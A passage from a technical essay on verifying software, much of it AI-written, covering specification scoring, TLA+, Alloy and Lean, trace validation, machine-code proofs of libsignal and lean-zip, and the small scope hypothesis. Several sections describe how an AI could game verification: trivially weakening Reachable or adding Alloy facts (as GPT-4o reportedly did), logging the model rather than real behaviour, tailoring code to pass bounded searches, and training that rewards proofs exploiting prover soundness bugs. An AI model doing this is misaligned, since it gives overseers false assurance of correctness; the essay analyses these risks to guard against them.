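An older way to score a specification is to make many small changes to the code and count how often verification fails. By this method, the AI's specification scored 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. But the score doesn't show what to fix. The *Spec-Harness* tool instead takes a correct input and output, such as "a" and "A", changes the output to a wrong one, such as "B", and uses the verifier to check whether the specification rules it out. It runs separate checks for conditions that are too weak and conditions that are too strict. With this feedback, Codex and Claude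 Code wrote good specifications for more tasks, even when the researchers scored them on new tests. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a similar score and a language model to generate wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow, such as off-by-one results.

These tests measure whether a specification is strong, not whether it's right. *Spec-Harness* gets its correct outputs by running an existing program, so if that program has a bug, the tool penalises a specification that forbids the bug. In Maji's first experiment, both models shared the same extracted facts, and the specifications rejected every deliberate error. But a specification that requires an age of at least 21 where the doctors wrote 18 can still get a perfect score on such a test.

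### Running the specification before proving anything

A model checker can show what a specification allows before anyone pays for a proof. For the ticket shop, the user can give TLC a property that ought to fail:

```
NeverSells == sold = 0
```

On the repaired shop, TLC should report a two-step violation in which one client checks and then buys. If it reports no error, the shop never sells anything, and a proof of `NoOversell` would be worthless. In Alloy, a `run` command that asks for a seat with a buyer makes the same check. Sergey caught the faulty AI-written models of Floodset this way.

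The check takes seconds on a small model, and an agent can do it unaided, since TLA+ has an official tool that lets agents run the model checker. Of these safeguards, it probably gives the most benefit for the effort. But it covers only what somebody thinks to check, so a team that never considers refunds won't look for a run that includes one.

### What the person approving it has to read

Here is the ticket shop's main property in three languages. In Lean:

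```
theorem noOversell (s : Shop) (h : Reachable s) : s.sold ≤ s.capacity
```

In TLA+:

```
NoOversell == sold <= capacity
```

In Alloy, with seats as objects:

```
assert NoDoubleSale { always (all s: Seat | lone s.buyers) }
```

The TLA+ version is the easiest, and almost anybody could approve it. The Alloy version reads nearly like English once you know that `lone` means "at most one". The Lean version needs the most explanation, although its conclusion is the same simple inequality. In each case, though, the approver also has to read other parts of the file:

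| | Meaning in English | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | In every state the shop can reach, sales do not exceed capacity | The definitions of `Shop` and `Reachable` |
| TLA+ | Sales do not exceed capacity | The starting state, the possible steps and the settings given to TLC |
| Alloy | No seat ever has two buyers | The facts and the scope |

An AI could make any of the three hold trivially without changing the line itself. In Lean, it could define `Reachable` so that only the starting state counts as reachable. In TLA+, it could give the buying step a condition that is never true. In Alloy, it could add a fact that no seat has two buyers, much as GPT-4o did with Flipper's unique names.

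The ranking can change with the property. TLA+ and Alloy have short operators for liveness, whereas in plain Lean the user usually has to define infinite runs first. A rule about who can see a shared file is often shortest in Alloy. A Lean theorem can be readable when it describes a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as a compression routine.

Researchers do not seem to have asked the people who approve specifications to compare the three languages. In research that Siu and colleagues cite, people who had studied temporal logic were fairly good at translating formulas into English, but made more mistakes translating English into formulas. This is encouraging because approvers mostly read, but the capture-the-flag players had English versions and still approved bad specifications. They had trouble imagining what a specification would allow, so an approver probably gains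 more from a few example runs than from a more readable notation. TLC and Alloy routinely produce such runs, while a Lean user has to write a program to generate them or use a tool such as Veil.

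## Whether the result holds for the code that runs

A specification can state exactly what its owner wants and still give no protection if the team verifies something other than the code it runs. TLC and Alloy search models, and many proofs in Lean or Rocq concern a simplified version of a program, but customers use compiled code on a real machine.

Suppose the ticket company verifies the locked design, in which a client finds a seat and takes the lock in a single step, and then asks an AI agent to write the code. The agent's program checks for a seat, takes the lock, adds 1 to `sold` and releases the lock. This resembles the design, but two clients can both find the last seat before either takes the lock, so the company can oversell again. The proof is still valid for the design but doesn't apply to this program.

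Verifying a design can be worthwhile even so. Category Labs began modelling its blockchain's fee rule in Rocq when the rule existed only as a written proposal, and found the first bug within a few weeks. The proof covered only the model, but the company's engineers later proved that the C++ function that applies the rule is equivalent to the model. A team that can't do this has to connect the model to the code in some weaker way.

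### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Specula's agents use trace validation, in which TLC replays the program's logs against the model. Starting from the model's initial state, TLC looks for a step that matches the first log entry, such as "A found a seat", then one that matches the next entry, and so on. Where the log leaves out a variable, TLC tries every value the model allows. If TLC reaches the end of the log, the model allows the run. If no step matches an entry, the model and the program differ, and somebody has to work out which is wrong.

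For the agent's faulty shop, a log might begin "A found a seat, B found a seat". In the model, A holds the lock after the first entry, so B cannot find a seat, and TLC rejects the run at the second entry. But if A buys before B checks, TLC accepts the log. A quiet website would produce mostly logs of this kind, so the program could pass thousands of these checks and still oversell when the site gets busy.

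The blogger who reviewed SysMoBench asks what a team has established after it has both validated traces and checked the model. Call the set of everything the code can do *C*, everything the model allows *M*, and everything that satisfies the required property *P*. The team wants to know that

> *C* ⊆ *P*

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". A proof about the model gives *M* ⊆ *P*, and a model checker gives the same for the part of *M* that it searched. The missing link is *C* ⊆ *M*. Trace validation supplies it only for the runs that somebody recorded.

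This leaves unexamined anything the code can do that nobody recorded, which the blogger considers risky. It also leaves unexamined anything the model allows but the code never does, which is probably harmless but can cause false alarms. The blogger has no way to estimate the size of either group, so doesn't know how long a team should keep checking more runs.

A team can find more mismatches between the model and the program by recording runs under heavy load or with forced pauses, since these make unusual orderings of events more likely. Adding the logging used to take people up to four days for each system in SysMoBench, and agents can now do much of it. But an agent might write logging that records the behavior specified in the model instead of what the program did, so somebody should review the logging code too.

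### Running two versions side by side

Amazon uses differential testing for Cedar, its language for access rules such as "managers may edit this folder". The engineers maintain Cedar's core both as production code in Rust and as a shorter model in Lean. They prove theorems about the model, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. A test program generates random rules and requests, gives them to both versions and compares the answers. If the answers differ, at least one version has a mistake.

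The Lean model is itself a program that can supply the right answer for any request, so the testers don't have to work out expected answers by hand or wait for real users to produce interesting cases. The proofs can also take little effort. One of the larger ones, which shows that Cedar's checker for faulty rules is sound, took 18 person-days.

The theorems still apply only to the Lean version, and the evidence that the Rust version behaves the same way is that the two agree on a large sample of inputs. Cedar suits this approach because a decision depends only on the rules and the request. In the ticket shop, the outcome also depends on the order of events, so a tester would have to generate orderings as well as inputs. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the same model writes both versions, as with the two AI readings of clinical trial criteria.

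Anthropic's prototype FlashProve shows that a proof about one program can leave open whether the code in daily use is correct. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it has two programs for checking these proofs. The slow one is in Lean, and a theorem establishes that it accepts only the statements it should. The fast one, for daily use, is in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the team warns that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code may not match, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. This caution seems right for a security tool, because an attacker will look for inputs that nobody tested.

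### Translating the code into the prover

A translator removes the need for a separate hand-written model. Aeneas turns Rust code into Lean functions, and the user proves theorems about the result. Take a Rust function that records a sale:

```
fn sell(sold: &mut u32) { *sold += 1; }
```

Aeneas would turn it into roughly this:

```
def sell (sold : U32) : Result U32 := sold + 1#u32
```

The Rust function changes `sold` in place, whereas the Lean function returns a new number. This simplification is safe because Rust's compiler prevents other code from accessing `sold` during the change. `Result` means that the function may return a value, crash or run forever. If `sold` already holds the largest number that fits in 32 bits, the addition fails, so a proof that `sell` always succeeds must rule that case out.

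Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning the published standard for an algorithm into a Lean specification, translating the Rust code with Aeneas, and proving that the translated code matches the specification. AI agents help with the proofs. The engineers don't have to rewrite their code for the prover.

Other projects have had more difficulty. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes verifying cryptographic code with Aeneas and hax, a similar tool that relies on annotations and handles some patterns that Aeneas doesn't. The company, which sells this verification as a service, could not translate calls to outside libraries and had to replace general-purpose functions with versions for one specific type of data. The method also doesn't cover "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer switches off some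 of the compiler's checks.

When production code was too complicated to translate, the engineers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler Rust program and verified that. The company describes the simpler program as semantically equivalent to the original but does not mention proving it. For those functions, the proof again covers a different program from the one that runs. An AI agent that rewrites code in this way might well remove the bug that the proof should have exposed from the simpler version but not from production.

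Even when the translation is complete, users have to trust more than the translator. For one of its verification projects, the Ethereum Foundation also lists the assumption that later steps, such as compilation, don't change what the code means. As with the Dafny example, a theorem about `sell` would not reveal a race between two clients.

C programmers can do something comparable with VST, a Rocq framework for proving properties of C programs. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had AI agents prove that parts of a widely used decompression library never misuse memory. The agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. The work exposed a case involving empty input where the program's behaviour is undefined under the C standard. The proof depends on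 assumptions about functions outside the verified parts. It also applies to the C source as CompCert defines its meaning, so a user who builds the library with another compiler has to trust that compiler.

These restrictions should matter less for new AI-written code than for old human-written code. A company can tell an agent from the start to avoid unsafe Rust, keep outside libraries away from the important functions and stick to patterns that Aeneas supports. Few human programmers would accept these rules across a whole project.

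### The lean-zip story

A team can also write the program itself in the prover's language. Ten AI agents did this with lean-zip, the version of the zlib compression library from Kim Morrison's experiment. They wrote both the code and the proofs. With shortened names, the main theorem is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
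```

This round-trip theorem holds at every compression level for data smaller than 1 GiB, which is a strong guarantee for people who compress their own files. It would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the compression format and its checksums, are needed too. The theorem covers only files that `compress` produced, but an attacker is more likely to send a file that no legitimate program would produce.

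*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan asked Claude to attack lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used several tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. It found no memory fault in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs.

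It did find two faults elsewhere, both involving a number in the header of a ZIP file that gives the size of the compressed data. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no theorems about it, and it passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the real size of the file. The header of a 156-byte file could therefore give a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would request more memory than the machine had and crash.

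The other fault was in Lean's runtime, a body of C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as allocating memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24, because it needs 24 for bookkeeping. It holds the total as a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. If the header claims the largest possible size, the sum is

> (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) + 24 = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23, which wraps to 23

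The runtime then allocates 23 bytes and lets the program read far more than that into them, overwriting the memory that follows. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean's developers had a fix pending when Gopinathan updated the post.

Gopinathan regards the clean result for the verified code as the remarkable part, and points out that the bugs random testing found in CompCert were also in unverified parts. That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't show how much the proofs contributed to the result. The tools looked mainly for memory errors and crashes, and Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs even without proofs, as does safe Rust. To measure what the proofs added, Gopinathan would have needed to run the tools on an unverified Lean version too, or to look for wrong output.

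Provers work well for functions that turn an input into an output, but they are awkward for code that reads files or uses a network. Developers therefore tend to leave input handling unverified, although an attacker's data enters there. In lean-zip, proving that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have stopped the malicious file from reaching the fault in the runtime.

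### Proofs about compiled libraries

A prover can also work on the executable, the file of instructions that the processor runs. The user needs a formal model of the processor, which defines how each instruction changes memory and the processor's registers (its small internal stores). Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof covers the instructions themselves and would fail if the compiler had introduced a bug that breaks the property. The method works for any programming language, but the proofs can be long because one line of source code can become many instructions.

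Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used this method to verify open-source libraries from their fuzz tests, in a project published in October 2026. People had written the libraries and the tests, and Rocq checked Claude's proofs. According to РБК-Україна, the proofs establish that 239 entry points (places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library) in 123 libraries do not crash under stated conditions. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to the title of Smith (2026).

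The work also found bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try inputs this large, because they can usually run more cases by keeping them small. Another let a program read outside its permitted memory if it handled files in a particular order. Claude repaired the faults it found and proved the repaired versions.

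The proofs cover only programs that run on a single thread, carry all their library code in one file and use RISC-V, a processor design that is uncommon in phones and laptops. They also assume a simplified model of Linux. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with the C library glibc loaded separately. Compiling the same source for those processors produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover. The bug fixes still help everyone, because they change the source.

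In mid-September 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 began a project to verify binaries in the more common setting, using AI models with expert guidance. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows why this is harder. Before a program's own code starts, glibc runs an elaborate start-up routine that compares two pieces of text. In musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, that comparison takes 14 instructions on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor takes 316 instructions, with 45 jumps.

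Zellic has so far released an early version of its model, with proofs of some properties of particular programs. The main theorem covers a program from launch to exit and shows that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, including what it can print.

The result depends on strict assumptions: the processor must match the one in Zellic's test machine, the operating system must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside may interfere with the program. The model also leaves out programs with several threads, so it would not cover the ticket shop's race if the clients ran as threads. A company with several types of server would need to extend the result before relying on it, but the project was only six weeks old when Leip announced it.

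### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Not crashing is a modest requirement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code connects machine code to the protections that users of a messaging app actually want. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, applied it to libsignal, the main implementation of the Signal protocol. People wrote libsignal, and AI agents wrote the proofs. They cover how two users agree on a first secret key and how their apps keep replacing it as messages go back and forth. The main properties are:

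- *Handshake secrecy*: an outsider cannot learn the first key.
- *Authentication*: each user is talking to the person they think they are.
- *Forward secrecy*: someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: once an intruder has lost access, later messages become private again.

The team worked in stages, which Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes:

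1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of ARM instructions, memory and Linux processes.
2. Researchers and agents turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications.
3. Agents wrote just over 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's design.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code behaves as the specifications require.

The process took four weeks. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, people have to trust the specifications and the definition of the ARM processor, which total about 26,000 lines. The proofs are 250 times as long, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to check by eye.

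To test the method, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents didn't find a proof. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew what they were.

Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* sets out the result's large exclusions. The proof covers conversations between two people but not group chats, accounts on several devices, or some of the protection against quantum computers. The researchers assumed that certain basic cryptographic functions are secure and did not verify the code for those functions. They also did not examine the rest of the Signal app, or WhatsApp and Google Messages, which use the same protocol. Tom's Hardware adds that if malicious code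 elsewhere in an app copied users' messages, such a proof would probably not catch it.

DeepMind also had a head start, because experts had studied Signal's protocol for years. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how the company Cryspen helped analyse and improve the key agreement from 2023, and later worked with Signal on the design and implementation of a new part of the key-replacement system. Even with this head start, most of the DeepMind team's effort went into specifications. The researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired that the team wants to avoid a world in which AI both sets the goals and writes the proofs, because it would then be sitting exams it had written itself.

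Signal may soon allow a comparison of methods, because the Beneficial AI Foundation is funding a separate project, Signal Shot, to verify Signal's Rust code through Aeneas. A proof about the source applies to every device the source is compiled for, provided the translator and the compilers are correct. DeepMind's proof needs neither assumption but covers only one compiled version. A team may reasonably prefer to verify the source if it supports many platforms, or the machine code if it ships one device.

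### What a machine-code proof still assumes

A model of a processor can be wrong. The organisation that maintains the RISC-V design also publishes an official formal model of it, but researchers modelling x86 have to work from Intel's manual and from how real chips behave. Programs with several threads make modelling harder because the model must also define when one processor core's writes become visible to another. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which used AI agents to verify the small operating system xv6, lists its model of shared memory among its assumptions.

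The verified file must also be the file that runs. This is easiest to confirm on a public blockchain, where anyone can download the exact instructions in use. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) uses these instructions to prove properties of programs running on Ethereum. The proofs still depend on an accurate record of where the instructions came from, and on definitions that match Ethereum's behavior. Tests can support that match, but no theorem can establish it. A company that doesn't run its software on a blockchain could compute a digital fingerprint of the verified file and set its servers to run only files that match it.

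The machine-code results above cover one program on one machine. The ticket shop's two servers, each with its own lock, would still oversell even if both ran a verified executable. A proof about the whole shop would need a model of both servers and the storage they share, so machine-code proofs don't replace the design models that TLA+ users write.

### What carries over to AI-written code

The machine-code projects above verified software that people wrote. The logic applies equally to AI-written code, because who wrote an instruction makes no difference to the processor or the kernel. But the 123 libraries came with fuzz tests, and Signal came with years of published analysis. New AI-written software may have only a short prompt and some tests written by the same AI, so somebody has to supply an independent description of what the code should do.

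AI-written code also has the advantage that the agent can change the program to suit the proof. The clearest example is *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), in which AI agents guided by one Microsoft researcher wrote a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages, and then proved a theorem about the finished executables for RISC-V and x86. Like the engines in web browsers, it includes a *just-in-time compiler*, which turns a program into machine code as the program runs. Attackers often target these compilers because a web page supplies the program and the resulting code runs with few restrictions.

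The theorem establishes that, for any JavaScript program, the engine never executes an illegal instruction, touches forbidden memory or makes a malformed request to the operating system. This guarantee includes machine code that the engine generates while the program runs. To cover that code, the agents first proved that a Lean model of the compiler produces safe code for every program, and then that the real compiler produces exactly what the model does.

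The proof affected the engine's design. For example, the engine stops cleanly if function calls nest more than 20,000 deep or a piece of text gets too long, because parts of the proof would have failed without such limits. The work also uncovered mistakes in the AI-written code. The engine relied on all its data being below a certain memory address, which was not always true, and it did not check whether an important clean-up step for new machine code had succeeded.

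The theorem is about safety, so an engine that gave wrong answers could satisfy it. Ebner's agents checked the answers by ordinary testing, comparing the engine's output with that of Node.js, a standard JavaScript system. The theorem also doesn't rule out writing the wrong data to memory that the program is allowed to use, although the proof contains stronger facts that exclude much of this. The engine supports only part of JavaScript.

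SafeJIT, xv6 and seL4 have similar amounts of code, so they give a rough idea of how AI has changed the work:

| | SafeJIT | xv6 | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | AI | People | People |
| Who wrote the proof | AI | Mostly AI | People |
| What the proof covers | Machine code | Machine code | C source |
| Lines of source code | 6,500 | 6,657 | 8,700 |
| Lines of proof | 485,000 | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
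| Proof lines per line of code | 75 | 240 | 23 |
| Time | 4 weeks, including the code | 102 days | 20 person-years |

The table doesn't rank the projects, because they prove different theorems. The seL4 proof, for example, covers everything the kernel does, not just safety. But a human team could not realistically have written a proof with 75 lines for each line of code, and Ebner considers this practical for agents.

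The biggest remaining problem is that software changes. A new version of the program, or even of the compiler, produces different instructions, and AI agents revise code far more often than the seL4 team did. Agents can also repair proofs, but DeepMind has not published the cost of the Signal work, so it is hard to know how often a company could afford to repeat it. For now, machine-code proofs look most practical for small components that rarely change and are directly exposed to attackers, such as decoders and cryptographic libraries. The ticket shop's code might change every week, so the company would probably do better to translate the selling function into a prover's language and keep comparing recorded runs with its TLA+ model.

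## Whether a finite search is enough

When a model checker or Alloy finishes without finding an error, it has checked every case within the limits somebody chose, whereas a proof covers all cases. For the ticket shop, a clean run of TLC shows that the shop never oversells with, say, two clients and one seat, while a Lean theorem shows this for any number of clients and seats. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents prove TLA+ models correct, describes the limit in the same way, and nobody really disputes it. The camps disagree about how likely it is that errors appear only outside the chosen limits.

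### How a scope can mislead

These are TLC's results for the original ticket shop, which has no lock:

| | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 client | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2 clients | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 3 clients | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Each client in this model buys at most one ticket, so the shop can oversell only if there are more clients than seats. An engineer who checks the broken code with three clients and five seats will find no error. A larger search can also miss the bug. With twenty clients and twenty seats, TLC visits about 3.5 billion states and finds no error, but with two clients and one seat it finds the bug within nine states.

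This mistake is harder to make in Alloy, because a scope of three means at most three objects of each type, so one check covers every combination of up to three clients and three seats. TLC checks only the exact numbers in its configuration file, so the user has to run it for each combination or rewrite the model to let the starting state have any capacity in a range.

The size of the smallest counterexample also depends on the model. In the Alloy version of the shop, clients choose particular seats, so two clients can choose the same seat while another is free. That version fails with two clients and two seats.

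### The small scope hypothesis

In *Alloy*, Jackson justifies searching small cases with the *small scope hypothesis*, that "most bugs can be demonstrated with small counterexamples". If so, checking all the small cases will probably reveal any given bug. The hypothesis is plausible because most errors involve only a few things at once. The ticket race, for example, needs only two clients and one seat.

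The hypothesis is a claim about the mistakes people tend to make, so it needs evidence. Jackson reports that in many Alloy case studies that repeated their analysis at several scopes, a small scope would have caught every bug discovered. This evidence is partly circular, because the analyses would probably have missed a bug that needs fifty objects. A better test starts with faults known independently of the analysis.

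In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues planted faults in ten Java data structures, such as search trees and hash tables. They used a program to make between 205 and 297 altered versions of each, for instance by changing `<` to `<=`, then ran every version on all valid inputs up to a certain size. With a size limit of five or seven, depending on the structure, the tests exposed more than 90% of the altered versions for eight structures and just under 90% for the other two. Many of the undetected versions were probably not faulty. For one of the two structures below 90%, every undetected version that the team inspected behaved exactly like the original.

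They also compared all inputs up to a given size with an equal number of random inputs that could be one size larger. The complete set caught more faults in five structures, the same number in three and fewer in two. But the size limit can't be too small. Trees of up to four nodes exercise every line of the code that removes an item from a search tree, yet they miss a fault in a loop that goes wrong on its second pass, because reaching that pass takes a tree of five nodes.

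These results are encouraging, but a one-word change to a textbook program is the kind of fault one would expect to show up early. Real failures are a harder test. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems, including Cassandra and Redis. They worked out the smallest number of machines on which each failure would occur:

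| Machines needed | All 198 failures | The 48 that hit most or all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 2 or fewer | 84% | 86% |
| 3 or fewer | 98% | 98% |

Triggering 90% of the failures also took no more than three events each, such as starting a service or writing a file, though the order of the events usually mattered.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it mostly avoids the circularity in the Alloy studies. Users typically ran into these failures on large clusters, and the researchers found afterwards that a few machines would have been enough to produce them. The sample still leans towards failures that developers understood, since Yuan and colleagues chose only ones that developers had confirmed and resolved. Three machines can also have an enormous number of states, and checking a model reveals a failure only if the model includes the events that cause it.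 Nearly a quarter of the failures needed a configuration change, which a designer could easily leave out of the model.

The number of steps matters as well as the number of machines. Nine-tenths of the bugs that Specula's breadth-first searches found were within 18 steps of the start, but Cheng and colleagues say that many bugs lie deeper than such a search can reach in the time available.

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) offers weaker support. It generated examples to distinguish 16 candidate Alloy specifications for 28 problems, at scopes from three to seven. Larger scopes did not reduce the number of examples needed. This suggests small examples distinguish specifications well, but the experiment didn't count missed faults.

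### The exceptions tend to involve numbers

One failure in the 2014 sample needed more than 1,024 machines, because Redis hung only when client connections exceeded an operating system limit. The image-decoder bug that Anthropic and Theorem found similarly appears only with very large inputs.

In both cases, the failure occurs only after some quantity passes a threshold. A designer who thinks of the threshold can make it smaller in the model. If a model of Redis sets the connection limit at two, three clients are enough to reveal the failure. But knowing to include the limit is a large part of finding the bug, and many models leave such limits out. Tools that work on code, such as CBMC and Verus, can help because they check whole ranges of numbers at once and can find an overflow without counting up to it.

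### Faults written by AI or planted by an attacker

None of this evidence shows whether AI-written faults follow the same pattern. A program planted the faults in the Java study, the 2014 failures predate AI coding agents, and the Specula results do not separate AI-written code from human-written code. A straightforward test would be to collect confirmed bugs from AI-written systems and find the smallest case that triggers each one.

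Ordinary AI mistakes will probably look much like human ones, because AI models learned to program from human code. A missing lock, for example, causes a failure with two clients whether a person or an AI left it out. This may change when an agent keeps repairing its work until a search passes. If the agent stops once the shop passes with up to three clients and three seats, any overselling that remains in the model must need more than three clients or more than three seats. Repairing against the search removes the small failures, so a clean result at that scope is weaker evidence about larger shops than it would be for code the agent wrote without seeing the results.

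An AI can also write something that is correct only within the scope. For example, it might define a loop-free network as one where no node can get back to itself in one, two or three steps. This definition is right for every network of up to three nodes, but it wrongly accepts a ring of four. The loop-free network was one of the 11 properties that Hong and colleagues gave to AI models, and their check, at Alloy's default scope of three, would have marked this answer as correct. Nothing suggests that the models gave this answer, but training an agent to pass such checks would not discourage it.

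The hypothesis offers no protection against a deliberate attacker. Someone who knows that reviewers search up to five clients can plant a fault that needs six. In the ticket shop, an attacker could make the code skip the lock after the thousandth sale. A search limited to three seats would never reach that sale. An attempt to prove the same code correct would fail, because the proof has to cover a shop that has sold a thousand tickets. Neither method would find the fault if the team checked a separate model that omits it.

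### When a finite search is complete

Some systems are finite. Suppose a theatre has three ticket windows and 200 seats, and each window sells tickets one after another using the lock. There are 201 states in which no window is partway through a sale (0 to 200 tickets sold) and 3 × 200 = 600 in which one window is (0 to 199 sold), for a total of 801. Once TLC has visited them all, the result is as complete as a proof for this theatre and doesn't depend on the small scope hypothesis. The same is true for many hardware controllers and for protocols between a fixed number of devices.

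In other cases, a theorem gives a *cut-off*, a size beyond which nothing new can happen. The simplest one concerns statements of the form

> there exist *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub> such that for all *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*m*</sub>, φ holds

where *k* is at least 1 and φ only says which objects are equal and which relations hold between them. If any example satisfies the statement, however large, so does one with at most *k* objects. To get it, keep the objects *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*k*</sub> and throw the rest away. The relations between the remaining objects haven't changed, and a rule that held for all the objects still holds for fewer of them.

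For example, suppose a file-sharing service has two rules. Nobody shares with themselves, and if *x* shares with *y* and *y* shares with *z*, then *x* shares with *z*. A designer wants to check that no two people can share with each other. A counterexample would need two people, *a* and *b*, who share with each other while everyone obeys the rules. Here *k* is 2, so a search with two people settles the question for any number of people. The search finds no counterexample, because if *a* shared with *b* and *b* shared with *a*, then *a* would share with *a*, which the first rule forbids.

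The argument fails if the designer adds a rule that everyone has shared with somebody, since the person they shared with may be among those discarded. No formula can give a cut-off for every design, because searching up to that cut-off would then be an algorithm for analysing everything that a language like Alloy can express, and Jackson points out that no such algorithm exists.

Some verification tools accept only protocols written in a restricted logic of this kind, which logicians call *effectively propositional*. Cao and colleagues object that this restriction rules out common ways of writing TLA+ models. The cut-off also applies to one step at a time, so it lets a tool decide whether a proposed invariant is inductive for any number of machines, but somebody still has to propose the invariant.

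### How far AI can find the invariant

Finding an inductive invariant has always been the main work in an unbounded proof, as the ticket shop's lock condition showed on a small scale. Automatic tools could find invariants for some protocols before language models arrived. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) reports that some of them find invariants for versions of Paxos, an agreement protocol, though the search can take hours. None of the tools the paper discusses had found the more complex invariant for its model of Raft.

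IC3Syn uses a language model to rule out bad states one at a time. It found invariants for all 29 protocols on which Cao and colleagues tested it, including an industrial protocol based on Raft that none of the four earlier tools in the comparison had solved. IC3Syn used only small versions of the protocols, but every invariant it found holds at any size. Small cases were therefore enough to suggest the right invariants, but it took a proof to confirm that they hold in general.

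*TLAPS-Bench* sets a harder task. The agent gets a fixed TLA+ model and a property, with no hints, and has to find the invariants and write the whole proof. One task, based on etcd's version of Raft, is to show that two servers never lead during the same term of office. The agent's successful proof relied on two stronger facts:

- Every leader has votes from a majority of servers.
- No server votes for two candidates in the same term.

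Any two majorities share at least one server. If there were two leaders in one term, that server would have voted for both, which the second fact rules out.

The best AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties (44%) in the November 2026 evaluation. The team retires tasks that have become too easy, so the rate on a typical protocol may be higher. The agents had no human help, but they relied on search, constantly using model checkers to test their invariants. They wrote proofs only about protocol models, so the score doesn't show whether the code that implements those models is correct.

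The same team also used AI agents to prove 14 properties of three *write-ahead logs*, in which a database records each change before making it. Engineers had already model-checked these designs heavily, and the proofs confirmed that their finite searches had missed no violations of these properties. That is a small point in favour of finite search, although a project that reports its successful proofs will contain few cases where the search was wrong.

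### Where each side is right

Advocates of finite search are right that it is enough for systems of fixed size and designs with a proven cut-off, where a proof would add little. They are also mostly right about early designs and ordinary mistakes. If the ticket company changes its shop every week and can refund the occasional double sale, it should search every combination of up to four clients and four seats after each change. The search takes very little computing, and any failure comes with a trace that an engineer or an agent can use.

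Advocates of proof are right to want more than a finite search when a system has no natural size limit and one failure would do serious harm, as with a consensus protocol that protects a bank's records. The same is true when the software's author might be hostile, or when an AI agent has had many chances to tailor its work to pass the search. Numerical limits are another good reason to want a proof, provided the proof covers the real code and not a model in which numbers can grow without limit.

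The choice between a finite search and an unbounded proof used to depend heavily on how much work it took to find the invariant. That work is decreasing quickly but unevenly. A team can now reasonably ask an agent for an unbounded proof of any stable, important protocol. If the agent fails, as the best model did on 39 of the 70 properties in *TLAPS-Bench*, the team still has its finite search and shouldn't take the failure as evidence that the design is wrong.

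## Whether the checker can be trusted with AI-written proofs

An unbounded proof is useful only if the checker would have rejected an invalid one. The developers of today's provers mostly assumed honest users. An engineer who wants a correct proof writes ordinary input and would be suspicious if the prover accepted something absurd, so a fault that only bizarre input triggers could go unnoticed for years without doing much harm.

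Training an AI on accepted proofs removes that protection. If one attempt in a million happens to hit a fault in the checker, the training rewards it just as it would a real proof, and similar attempts become more common. A single fault of this kind, known as a *soundness bug*, is enough to make the prover accept a contradiction, and it will then accept any statement, including that the original ticket shop never oversells.

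### The faults of 2026

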